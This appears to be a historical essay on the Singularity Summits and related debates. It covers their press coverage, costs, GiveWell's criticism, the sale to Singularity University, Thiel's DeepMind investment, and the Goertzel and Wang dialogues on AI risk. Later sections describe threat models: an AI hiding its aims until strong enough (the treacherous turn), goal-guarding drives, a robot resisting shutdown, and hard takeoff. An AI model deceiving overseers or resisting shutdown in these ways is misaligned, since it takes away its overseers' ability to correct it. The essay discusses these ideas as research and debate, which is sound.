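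The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* (2010) opened at a reception for the 2010 Summit in a plush San Francisco apartment, among scientists and futurists "bankrolled by the Silicon Valley dollar". The newspaper asked in the subheading whether futurists were leading everyone towards a "nerdocalypse". Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* (2010) reported Vassar's line that robots were going to kill you and everyone you love, or else you were going to live forever. The line is a memorable summary of the Institute's view that the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad, but it leaves out what might persuade a sceptic, such as why a machine would kill people and what a designer could do about it.

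The Summits' greatest publicity success was a TIME cover story, Lev Grossman's "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". The Foresight Institute (2011), a nanotechnology organisation that welcomed the article, dates the issue to 21 February 2011. MIRI's page about the Summits gives 2010, an understandable slip because Grossman described scenes from the August 2010 Summit. He built the article around Kurzweil and began with Kurzweil's appearance on a television game show in 1965. Millions of people saw the cover on news-stands that week, and it presented the Summit's subject as a promise of immortality in 2045.

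Reporters had good reason to write about Kurzweil, who was famous and made definite predictions. The pattern continued until the Summit ended in 2012. Mic's *Human Immortality*, a report on that year's meeting, opened with quotations from several speakers, one of whom said that solving the problem of friendly AI was "the key to saving the world". It then described the future the speakers predicted, in which everyone would live forever and poverty and violence would no longer exist.

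### What the Summit cost and earned

The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, according to the LessWrong analysis, which found the expense spread over several parts of the tax return. At $50 a ticket, the Institute would have needed 2,032 buyers to cover that, more than twice the highest estimate of the audience, so donors or sponsors must have paid for at least half of it. At the 2009 price, 204 buyers would have covered the same cost, although the later meetings were bigger and more expensive to run.

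According to the analysis, costs rose every year, income from tickets and sponsors kept up with them, and the Summit first made a surplus in 2010. (The analysis also describes admission as free until 2008, which Emerson's $50 announcement contradicts.) The author had expected the Summit to lose money, was pleasantly surprised, and concluded that whatever good it did took nothing away from the Institute's other work. This goes a little too far, because a two-day conference with more than 20 speakers takes up months of somebody's time, which a very small staff could have spent on research.

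In February 2011, people from the Institute told a charity evaluator that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive". They said the Institute spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. The Institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than the 2007 Summit had cost.

The Institute did not run the Summit mainly for profit, though. In its strategic plan of August 2011, it gave the event three purposes: to spread its core message, to raise funds, and sometimes to bring "new top-level researchers" to work on problems related to AI. It hoped to find corporate sponsors and expand abroad, perhaps to Australia, if it could do so profitably. It also explained that a record of prestigious speakers made it easier to recruit popular ones.

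The plan cited three speakers who had gone on to produce important work as proof that the Summit led to research: Chalmers, Omohundro and the economist James Miller. Chalmers is the best example because he was an eminent philosopher from outside the Institute's circle. Omohundro was already working on self-improving AI when he spoke in 2007, so the Summit mainly gave him an audience.

### GiveWell's doubts

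Holden Karnofsky was the kind of newcomer the Institute wanted to win over. He had co-founded GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities based on evidence that they work, and his readers kept asking him about the Institute. In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, that managing them deserved serious discussion, and that it was a shame so many people laughed it off. He did not think the Institute was a good place to give money, but he wanted to learn more, so he planned to attend that year's Summit and encouraged others to go too.

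Readers challenged Karnofsky in the comments, and one asked whether even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would do more good than any charity that helps people alive today. Karnofsky agreed with this if taken literally, but saw an enormous gap between it and the conclusion that people should fund organisations working on such risks. It bothered him that the argument would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people carrying it out. He compared it to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over the wallet.

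The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied by comparing the case to voting. In some swing states, one vote has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks voters are being mugged. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average, counting only people alive at the time. A one in 10 million chance of achieving that is therefore worth seven lives, and Beckstead thought it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could do as much.

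Karnofsky answered that he had nothing against small probabilities, and would pay to prevent a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. But he found the arguments so unconvincing that he could not say the Institute's chance of success was above any particular number. Beckstead, unlike Karnofsky, thought a person that unsure could still say "at least one in a billion". He compared it to guessing that copper has at least a one in a thousand chance of doing very well over 30 years. His comparison works better for the risk than for the Institute's ability to reduce it, which was what Karnofsky doubted.

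Karnofsky (2011) published notes of his February interview with Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's fellowship programme, and others. By then he agreed that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a friendly one, if it came first, would do astronomical good, but he lacked a reason to think this team could bring that about. Many impressive people were loosely connected with the Institute, for instance by speaking at the Summit, but few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

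That is a fair criticism of what a conference can do for a cause, and the count of talks supports it. The Institute's representatives replied that Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, did endorse them. The Institute was also trying to publish in academic journals to earn more respect. Karnofsky suggested that people with rare insight into AI should be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition. The representatives answered that spreading knowledge about how to build general AI might be dangerous, so the Institute had a principled reason not to provide the evidence he was asking for.

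In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that he still endorsed all three points of his original post, so if he went to the 2010 Summit as planned, it had not changed his mind. That May he went further in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), arguing that the Institute's claims for the importance of its work were wrong as well as poorly argued, and that its work might increase the risk of a catastrophe. He also questioned whether it had suitable people and a suitable structure, and GiveWell did not recommend it. He had taken the danger seriously from the start and wanted better arguments and better results, so more publicity for the danger could not have met his objections.

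### The last Summit and the sale

The seventh Summit took place at the Masonic Center on Nob Hill in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October 2012. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) listed two-day tickets at $635, with the price due to rise on 15 August. The press report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted gives $795 for a two-day pass, almost 16 times the price in 2007.

The speakers, as distinguished as in earlier years, included the Nobel prize-winning psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Peter Norvig of Google, Steven Pinker on the history of violence, and Temple Grandin on how differently people think. Julia Galef showed a picture of a replicant about to die in the film *Blade Runner*. She compared people to the replicant because they had learned from science that they were survival machines that DNA had built to copy itself. Muehlhauser's "The Singularity, Promise and Peril" was the only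 talk whose title mentioned danger from AI.

Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute presented a study he had done with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. It covered 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. In every decade, many predictors had placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' predictions did not clearly differ from amateurs'. Armstrong and Sotala advised people to admit that nobody knew the date and to plan for both early and late arrival. MIRI has since added a note that the findings rest on an error in the dataset, so the pattern is unreliable, though the advice does not depend on it.

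On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit. Kurzweil was co-founder and chancellor of Singularity University, which taught business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies at a NASA site in California. It also acquired the Singularity Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org. The Institute agreed to change its name and was to remain a co-producer of the Summit "in some succeeding years". Neither side gave a price in its announcement.

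The buyer planned to expand the Summit to cover the subjects it already taught, including energy, biotechnology, medicine, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design, with AI and robotics sharing a single track. The programme had been broadening for years, but until then an organisation worried about AI had chosen the speakers. MIRI's list of talks ends with 2012.

Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, gave his reasons in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He wrote that for 12 years the Institute had largely worked on building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, because it needed supporters and a pool of possible researchers. That community was now large enough for the Institute to find qualified people, if it could afford to hire them. He called this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". In the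 university's press release he added that "singularity" had taken on a broader meaning since 2000, and that a new name would prevent confusion between the two organisations.

The explanation is believable, but anyone selling a conference would say the same. Sixteen months earlier, the Institute had called the Summit a growing source of funds and made it one of four priorities. Since then, Vassar, whom the newsletter thanked for his part in the Summit's success, had stopped being president. Karnofsky had also told the Institute publicly that it needed better arguments, which another conference with famous speakers would not provide. Neither announcement mentions his criticism, so whether it influenced the decision is a guess.

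The Institute put most of the money from the sale into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", separate from its daily running costs. It had already tried out the work such a team might do. From 11 to 17 November, a month after the last Summit, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz worked at its Berkeley offices on one mathematical problem related to Friendly AI. The Institute mostly wanted to find out how large a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. The four thought they had produced the equivalent of one to three papers.

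## San Francisco, August 2010: founders and investors at the Summit

The best-known result of any Singularity Summit is Peter Thiel's investment in DeepMind, then a new London company that aimed to build AGI. Two of its founders gave talks at the fifth Summit, in San Francisco in August 2010, and pitched the company to Thiel during the same visit. Thiel and his venture capital firm became its first major investors. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

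### Two talks about building AGI

Demis Hassabis, 34, had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before he took up neuroscience at University College London. There he met Shane Legg, a New Zealander who worked on the theory of machine intelligence. The third founder was Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since Hassabis's schooldays.

In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article, Hodson describes Hassabis stalling on stage just before he said "AGI". Hassabis told the audience that some researchers had tried writing down rules for thinking, but he believed the brain's workings were too subtle for that. Others wanted to copy the brain's physical wiring, which he compared to trying to understand Microsoft Excel by watching a computer's transistors. He wanted to work at a level in between, borrowing the brain's general methods for handling information. As an example, he cited recent studies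 suggesting that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them. DeepMind's programs later learned to play games in a similar way, by going over their past attempts.

Legg's talk was called "Universal measures of intelligence". The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* also puts him on a panel about narrow and general intelligence with Yudkowsky, Goertzel and John Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist.

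Going by the titles and Hodson's description, neither founder discussed safety in his talk. That was normal for 2010, when only one talk in 20 was about danger from AI and Yudkowsky appeared only on the panel. A company that wanted to build AGI would not have seemed out of place.

### The chessboard

According to Hodson, the lecture was an "alibi", and Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit because he wanted one minute with Thiel. Hodson relied on 25 sources, most of them anonymous, and Hassabis refused to give an interview.

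"I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis later told Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) for *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article about the rivalries behind modern AI. According to the article, he spoke to Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, where a chessboard stood in the living room. Hassabis had once been the second-best player in the world under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved the game. According to Business Insider, he told Thiel that the best players understood the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to see him the next day with Legg and Suleyman.

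Metz and colleagues report that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and that all three founders already had some connection with Yudkowsky. Hodson attributes the meeting to the Summit invitation. The accounts are compatible, since an invitation would bring Hassabis into the same building as Thiel and an introduction would get him a conversation, but they differ on whether the conference or a personal contact was decisive.

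The accounts also differ on when the party took place. Big Think quotes a press report of a reception on Marina Boulevard that marked the start of the 2010 Summit. Thiel's house was in the same district, and he had held a party there to launch the 2007 Summit, so this reception may have been the party. If so, Hassabis had the conversation before he gave his talk. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman of OpenAI, puts the party after the talks, when the lecture could already have impressed someone.

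Hagey and Hodson disagree about the company's name as well. Hodson writes that Hassabis's opening slide showed the name "DeepMind" and a swirling blue logo, and that this was the first public mention of the company. According to Hagey, the company did not yet have a name. Hassabis did not formally found the company until 15 November.

Hodson and the New York Times reporters agree that Thiel invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time. Hodson puts the whole round at £2 million, so Thiel supplied 70% of it.

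The fullest account is probably Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. An online summary of it, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), reports that Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours, which gave him excellent access to one side of the conversation. According to *Book review*, a reader's LessWrong post about the biography, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because betting on AGI was so clearly contrarian. By late 2012 he would not invest more, because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.

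### Who persuaded whom

Legg, Hassabis and Thiel do not seem to have changed their minds about AI at the Summit. Legg was already worried about its dangers and had ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, with a discussion of them. Hassabis had been working towards AGI for years, and had studied the brain because he thought he needed to understand how it worked first. Thiel had been giving money to the Singularity Institute since at least early 2006.

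The Summit brought together people who already held their views. They may not have needed it, since Yudkowsky knew people on both sides and could have introduced them by email. But Hassabis was unknown to Silicon Valley investors, few of whom would have listened to a plan to build AGI in 2010. If he did spend a year getting himself invited, he must have thought the event was his best chance. The lecture probably mattered less than the people he could meet there.

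### The paradox and the founders' reply

Metz and colleagues see a "paradox" at the centre of the AI industry, in which the people who say they fear the technology most are among those most determined to build it. DeepMind was an early case. Its founders believed that understanding the risks made them uniquely placed to protect the world from them. The result was awkward for the Institute, which had spent years warning that nobody should build AGI without a design shown to be safe. Its conference and its best-known researcher had now helped a company that planned to build AGI find funding.

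Suleyman told the same reporters that he saw no contradiction. He said the technology would bring huge benefits, and the aim was to reduce the harm it might do without giving it up or pausing it. His position rests on an argument that Emerson had made for the Institute in 2006, which was that somebody would probably build such machines, so it was better if the builders had thought about the danger.

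The argument's strength depends on what such founders do differently, and DeepMind's sale to Google is the best test of that. DeepMind's founders required any buyer to agree that nobody would use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. Facebook offered more money but would not accept these conditions, and the founders' concern was sincere enough that they turned it down and sold to Google.

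How much protection it provided is less clear. Hodson describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind might create. One person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement had solid legal backing. But the board members' names were secret, and another source said that all three founders were members, which would have made the board less independent of them. According to the New York Times, the board first met in August 2015, about a year and a half after the sale.

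Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Then large companies began bidding for researchers. After a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, Google paid $44 million in an auction to hire Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. DeepMind also bid but dropped out early. This competition led Hassabis to decide that he had to give up DeepMind's independence and sell the company.

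Thiel's investment also led Hassabis to Elon Musk, whom he met about two years after the party at a conference organised by Thiel's fund. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there, which Musk had not considered. Musk soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology, lost his stake when Google bought the company, and helped to start OpenAI in late 2015. Some of OpenAI's researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

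Each step from Thiel's living room to the three companies also had other causes. Hinton's work in Toronto, to which the Summit contributed nothing, did far more to start the AI boom. The lunch is still the clearest example in this chain of someone being persuaded that AI was dangerous, and Musk responded by funding more AI development.

### What Thiel wanted from the Institute

Thiel explained his support for the Institute in an interview between sessions of the 2007 Summit, which Reason published as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He tried to give to causes with a horizon of 20 to 40 years that would benefit everyone a little and that no market would pay for. He thought companies could not wait that long, and governments and universities found such work too unconventional. He called the Institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem", praising the staff without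 endorsing their conclusions.

 

He would not put a probability on the singularity and said only that it was possible. But he thought the subject got less attention than it deserved, because people were bad at imagining computers running the world, while anyone could imagine a change in the climate.

Thiel already opposed slowing down. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued that people should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel answered that if virtuous people gave them up, evil people would develop them, and that only a totalitarian world state could enforce a ban. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard". Someone with these views could fund both research on safe AI and a company building AI without seeing a contradiction. The one surprise is that he backed such a company in 2010, because in 2007 he had considered its time horizon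 too long for a business.

Peter Thiel was funding the Singularity Institute before the first Summit, so the Summits were not what drew him in. *The Optimist*, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, dates his funding to 2005. In February 2006, three months before the Summit at Stanford, he offered $100,000 to match other donations, and in May 2007 he put up half of a $400,000 matching fund. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) gave his total as "more than $100,000", which looks low if donors gave enough to claim both offers in full. The $250,000 that the Institute reported receiving from him in February 2011 was a large part of its income for the year.

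MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, shows a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. The foundation is listed among past contributors, meaning those who have given less than $500 in the past five years. Thiel's first investment in DeepMind, £1.4 million, was larger than all these recorded gifts together. Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors made a return of 5,000%, which on £1.4 million would be about £70 million.

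### What he has said since

In a later talk at the Oxford Union, which a blogger transcribed in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), Thiel recalled that the Institute had once wanted to push technology forward while being "a little bit careful". When he renewed contact around 2015, it seemed to him to have declined into an "escapist Burning Man camp" and to have moved from transhumanism towards wanting to slow AI down. As confirmation of this change, he read out an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced that humanity would not solve AI alignment and should try to die with more dignity.

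He was right that the mood had darkened since the Institute wrote on its website about hastening the singularity, but he made the early years sound more optimistic than they were. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were already warning of catastrophe in 2006, and Bostrom did so at a Summit that Thiel helped to moderate.

In August 2024 Thiel told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he liked neither effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, nor "luddites", but that "this time around they are winning the arguments". He conceded a good deal in the interview, transcribed as *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). He thought a company that promised to be ethical and restrained was much more likely to cut corners than to keep its word. He also said he would probably want to become a luddite if the best story Silicon Valley could tell had people heading for the glue factory like old horses. But he rejected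 global control of computing power as a remedy because it sounded "even worse" to him than the danger, as a worldwide ban had in 2007.

A year later he put this in religious terms. In a lecture in September 2025, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Gizmodo, quoting recordings that the Washington Post had obtained, pointed out that Thiel was partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career. That December he made the remark quoted in the title of The Spectator's interview, *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), although he had been DeepMind's first big backer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reported in July that Thiel's Antichrist was a regulator of technology and the climate.

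Thiel's opinion of the Institute has changed much more than his fear of world government. He gave it money while he believed it wanted safe progress, but turned against its founder, Yudkowsky, once Yudkowsky was calling for an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence.

### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped develop Skype, became a funder by a different route. He named LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, as the main influence on him. By February 2011 the Institute was citing him as one of its prominent supporters. He first spoke at a Summit that autumn, in New York, after he had made up his mind.

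His talk was called "Balancing the trichotomy: individual vs. society vs. universe". According to people who discussed the video online, he sorted human concerns into three kinds, arranged in levels. People on the second level largely pursued social status. Those on the third cared about the long-term future, and he called them the "CL3 Generation". He said repeatedly that there was nothing wrong with being on another level.

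Most of those who commented on the talk liked it, and one called it a favourite, but several doubted that it would work on other audiences. One at first wanted to forward it to Bill Gates, then wondered how someone like Gates would take the suggestion that he was maximising his status when he could be doing what was best for the future. The same listener advised Tallinn to do some market research before trying the talk on a different audience, but allowed that such an insult might make a rich person reconsider. Another was reminded of the ranks in Scientology. The comments include only sympathisers' guesses about how outsiders would react, and no reactions from outsiders themselves. But the difficulty they identified was real, because Tallinn was well placed to speak to other wealthy people as an equal, and his scheme ranked them a level below him.

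Tallinn's own giving has lasted longer than Thiel's. MIRI lists him among its recent contributors, with a total of $1,631,447, less than $5,000 more than the Thiel Foundation's. It lists another $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from him. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes him as a co-founder of two organisations that work on existential risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

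Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. When a writer on LessWrong stated that Tallinn and Thiel had funded the company, Tallinn replied in the comments on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that this was "moderately misleading". He had taken no part in the first round, which followed the Summit, but his investment fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. At the reported sale price of $600 million to $650 million, that stake would have been worth at least $6 million, more than three times what MIRI lists him as giving in his own name.

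## October 2010: the AGI conferences' founder rejects the strong risk claim

Two months after the San Francisco Summit, Goertzel (2010), the founder of the AGI conferences, explained why the Singularity Institute had not convinced him in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He accepted that AGI might destroy humanity but denied that anyone had shown this to be likely.

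Goertzel knew the case well. In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, Goertzel's company in New York, and urged the staff to stop building AGI or at least to think hard about making it safe. On the same visit, Goertzel recalled in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Yudkowsky showed him a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. Goertzel later wrote a blurb for Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

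A quarrel on Goertzel's blog prompted the 2010 essay. He had written a post about his own AGI project, and readers influenced by the Institute filled the comments with hopes that it would fail before it killed everybody. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Others sent him similar messages privately. Goertzel thought this commenter probably had no direct link with the Institute, and he later blamed the nasty comments on its zealous followers, not its leaders. The Institute had won supporters, but some of them had adopted its conclusion in the most extreme form.

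He still praised the Summits, saying he had enjoyed all of them and that they had played a major part in advancing society's thinking about the future. But he thought the Scary Idea would do harm if it spread, and was glad that only "a rather small subset of the futurist community" believed it. Five Summits had taken place by then, so his remark implies that they had persuaded few futurists, and he was well placed to judge.

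### Possible and likely

Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI could too. He rejected the much stronger claim that anyone who made progress towards advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something close to it, was highly likely to end the human race. He worded this claim himself because he had heard many versions of it. He pointed out that someone who fully accepted it should neither build AGI nor publish theories of how to build it, and could hardly go on organising conferences for people who did both.

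Some invented figures show how far apart the two claims are. If there is a 50% chance of a hard takeoff, and a 40% chance that it would kill everyone, the risk from this route is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The risk would reach 90% if both chances were about 95%. Goertzel could accept the lower figure and still reject the Scary Idea. But a 20% chance of extinction would be an appalling gamble, and Bostrom had told the first Summit that even 1% or 2% deserved serious attention. Much of the Institute's case for caution therefore holds even if disaster is only possible.

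Goertzel answered that waiting is dangerous too, because people die every day whom advanced AGI might save. He also suspected humanity would need AGI's help to survive the other technologies it was inventing. He joked that people who held back beneficial AGI over speculative worries were killing his grandma. He also thought nobody could persuade the human race to stop.

How much weight the deaths should have depends partly on whose interests count. In *Superintelligence*, an essay about Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) admitted that it mattered a great deal to him personally whether a benevolent AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300, because he would probably be dead by 2300. He wrote that the difference might be small for society as a whole, though he did not find that argument fully compelling. The claim that people need AGI to protect them from other dangers is the better reason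 for hurrying, because it concerns the same long-term interests as the Institute's warning.

### The premises and the replies

Goertzel had never seen a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he pieced one together from what people around the Institute had told him. It had four premises, and he thought the conclusion followed if all four were true.

One premise was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. He found this "reasonably plausible", but wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. A LessWrong reader replied that human psychopaths are intelligent without being empathetic.

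Goertzel's better answer was that nobody proposed to build a random mind. He had made this point to Anna Salamon of the Institute in 2010, when she spoke to a class he was teaching at Rutgers. He described the exchange in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director. By his account, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI would almost surely destroy humanity unless its builders had based it on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she gave the random-mind argument. He replied that he wanted to build a roughly human-like mind with friendly-looking goals and then raise it with care. She fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

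This is only Goertzel's side of the conversation, but he is right that we can learn little about the minds engineers will build from the share of all possible minds that are unfriendly. But his objection does not show that careful raising would work. Another LessWrong reader observed that what you can teach a mind depends on the mind, and that tigers sometimes bite handlers who have cared for them for years.

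The next premise was that human value is complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose any respect for the real ones. Goertzel thought human value was fairly robust, because it had changed over the centuries and already took many forms. His critics answered that the real problem was getting human values into a machine in the first place, which was harder than programmers thought. They added that the changes he cited had all taken place among people, who share a basic brain design. Yudkowsky defended the premise in a paper at the next AGI conference, in August 2011.

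Goertzel also doubted that a hard takeoff was fairly likely, though he thought one was possible and could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. He disagreed with the Institute less than this suggests, because it mainly feared what would happen once a machine could improve itself, and gradual progress to that level could still be followed by a sudden jump. Gradual progress would, however, give researchers time to study weaker systems, which Goertzel's plan depended on.

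The remaining premise was that a hard takeoff would probably be fatal unless it began from a provably friendly design. Goertzel had no strong sense of the odds here either. He expected them to depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover over the coming decades.

On LessWrong, a critic compared the problem to ordinary programming. Software nearly always has bugs in the parts nobody has specifically tested, and nobody can test in advance how a machine will treat people once it is far more capable than they are. A machine that repairs its own bugs would help only if its standard for what counts as a bug matched its makers'. The analogy gives good reason to expect mistakes but less reason to expect fatal ones, because most bugs make a program crash or do something useless, while a dangerous AI would have to work extremely well in pursuit of the wrong goal.

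### Mickey Mouse

In the dialogue, Goertzel and Muehlhauser argued about whether a machine could be brilliant and still want something absurd. Goertzel's example was a machine that wanted to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by Goertzel's standards. A machine with that goal would see no reason to give it up, for the reasons Omohundro gave in arguing that machines would guard their goals.

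Goertzel's more practical reason for doubt was that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real machine would probably also depend on processes it did not deliberately control. Those processes might make it drift from some goals towards others, and he suspected that it would drop the Mickey Mouse goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and added that the Institute had none for the opposite view.

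He also rejected Omohundro's drives, which he thought would arise only if many separate AIs competed for resources. He thought a "mindplex", a network of minds less separate than people are, might develop instead. This objection doesn't answer all of Omohundro's case, because the chess robot that resisted being switched off had no rivals. Goertzel's doubt that real machines would follow explicit goals so closely is the more serious challenge, and resembles one that Armstrong and colleagues later made.

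Several readers of the dialogue thought less of Goertzel afterward. One complained that his intuitions were not precise enough to be wrong, and others were put off by his belief in extrasensory perception. A more sympathetic reader suggested that the two sides were picturing different machines. People on LessWrong tended to imagine an AGI as a program that takes its instructions literally, while Goertzel imagined something partly like a person. This difference explains much of the dispute, because an upbringing seems a natural safeguard for a person-like machine but a strange one for a program.

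### Could anyone prove an AGI safe?

Goertzel doubted that the Institute's remedy was possible even if the Scary Idea were true. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions. Computers obey the laws of physics, and scientists revise their understanding of those laws, so a new discovery might undermine the proof. He added, half seriously, that no proof could rule out aliens waiting to swoop down and eat humanity once it reached an IQ of 333.

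He had a more down-to-earth objection too. Engineers might prove that a system would always pursue some goal *G*, but they would still have to write "safety" or "friendliness" as a precise *G*. People understand their own values largely through experience and empathy, and he thought a machine would have to learn them by living among people, a process that does not lend itself to guarantees. He dismissed Yudkowsky's proposal for deriving human values, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, as great science fiction and "incredibly infeasible". (The idea, as Muehlhauser described it elsewhere, is that an AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be.)

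Finally, he strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. His own goal-preserving design, which he later presented in Oxford, might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be built.

These objections count more against the remedy than against the warning. If nobody can prove an AGI safe, and an unproven one is dangerous, the natural conclusion is to build none. Goertzel avoided that conclusion only because he also denied that unproven AGI was very likely to be fatal. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) explicitly took a middle position, arguing that a guarantee seemed unlikely but that holding AGI back and plunging recklessly into the unknown were not the only options. A LessWrong reader had said much the same in 2010. The reader doubted that a complete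 proof was feasible but still wanted researchers to move in that direction, because the usual practice was to publish everything and take no precautions.

### Artificial toddlers

Goertzel proposed that researchers learn about the ethics of AGI by experiment. They would first build early systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. They would study how these systems behaved and thought, and use the results to develop a theory of AGI and its ethics. Humanity would then decide whether to go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technologies from going wrong. He believed most AI researchers would find this plan sensible.

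Supporters of the Scary Idea objected that one of the early systems might take off before anyone had learned enough. They could also object that a weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence of what a powerful one would do. Bostrom later called this the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. Goertzel agreed that nobody could rule this out, but saw no reason to think it especially likely, and suggested studying it in systems below human level. Researchers have since run experiments like those he suggested, including the shutdown tests of 2025 and 2026, which support his view that people can learn something about safety from early systems.

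In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested that the builders of an AGI Nanny would probably still face the hard problem of making its goals survive as it rewrote itself. Goertzel complained that they gave no reason for this. He thought a nanny could be well above human intelligence without radically rewriting itself. Muehlhauser replied that advanced AIs would want to improve themselves anyway, and agreed that the idea deserved several papers of its own.

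### Pei Wang's objection

Pei Wang of Temple University, an AGI organiser who had worked with Goertzel on the 2006 workshop, was also unconvinced. He debated Muehlhauser in April 2012, and they published their exchange as *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012).

Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Such a system derives new goals from its experience that need not follow logically from the ones its designers gave it. He concluded that a friendly AI would mainly be the result of "proper education, not proper design". He thought designing a safe AI was as impossible as requiring parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals. Researchers would learn how to educate AGIs by working with young ones, so they had to know how to build AGI before they could know how to make it safe.

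Muehlhauser agreed that a machine's intermediate goals would change with experience, but argued that an advanced AI would protect its final goals. He also named work that needed no baby AGIs, such as having philosophers and AI researchers try to find out what people actually want. Wang was sceptical of that too, because people rarely agree on anything. He added that even a machine with perfect goals could do damage through ignorance in a new situation.

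Muehlhauser and Wang disagreed most sharply about what researchers should do. Muehlhauser wanted them to speed up work on safety and slow down work on making AI more capable. Wang answered that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down, and that banning research because of imaginary risks "damages humanity no less than risky research". Muehlhauser asked whether he would apply that principle to experiments that made bird flu deadlier. Wang did not address the comparison directly.

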